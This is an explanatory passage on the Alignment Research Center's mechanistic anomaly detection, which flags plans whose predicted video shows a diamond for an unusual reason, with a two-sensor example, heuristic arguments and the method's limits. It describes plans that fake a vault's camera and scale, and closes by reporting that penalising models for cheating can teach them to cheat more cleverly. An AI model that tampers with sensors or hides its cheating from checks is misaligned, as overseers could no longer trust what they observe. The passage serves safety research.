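The Alignment Research Center's later test for the diamond, mechanistic anomaly detection, does not need a reporter. Developers use trusted cases, in which nobody has tampered with the camera, to find out why the predicted video shows a diamond. They reject any new plan if that explanation does not account for the diamond in its predicted video.

Suppose two sensors, a camera and a scale, each report a diamond in 90% of the trusted cases. If the readings were independent, both would report one 81% of the time, but in fact they do so 90% of the time. The extra 9 points arise because a real diamond causes both readings. If a plan fakes both sensors, the readings still agree, but no longer because of a real diamond.

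This avoids several of the reporter's difficulties, because nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones and the explanation doesn't have to be readable. The labeller's judgment still matters in choosing the trusted cases, because if they include an unnoticed theft, the explanation could cover that kind of theft too. The method also detects only whether the cause is the usual one, so a new lamp in the vault that changes how the diamond appears on camera might raise a false alarm.

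The explanation must also be narrow enough to distinguish fake videos from real ones. "The predictor's weights produced this video" fails because it is true of every case. One way to deal with this is to reject a plan if any adequate explanation of the trusted cases does not cover it, even if a looser explanation does.

The hardest part is finding explanations. A mathematical proof of why a large network behaves as it does would probably be far too long to be practical, so the Center has worked on heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that can be corrected later. Such an argument treats two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. For example, if two parts of a circuit are each active half the time, the first estimate is that both are active at once a quarter of the time. That estimate changes when somebody notices that they share an input. When the Center proposed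 the method, it had no general procedure for finding such arguments in a large network. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks, which proved difficult, but anomaly detection only requires explaining one behaviour at a time.

The Center is still working on theory. According to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures from late 2026, he now leads the group, and its work is a backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. Christiano warns in the lectures that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available remedies is reliable yet.
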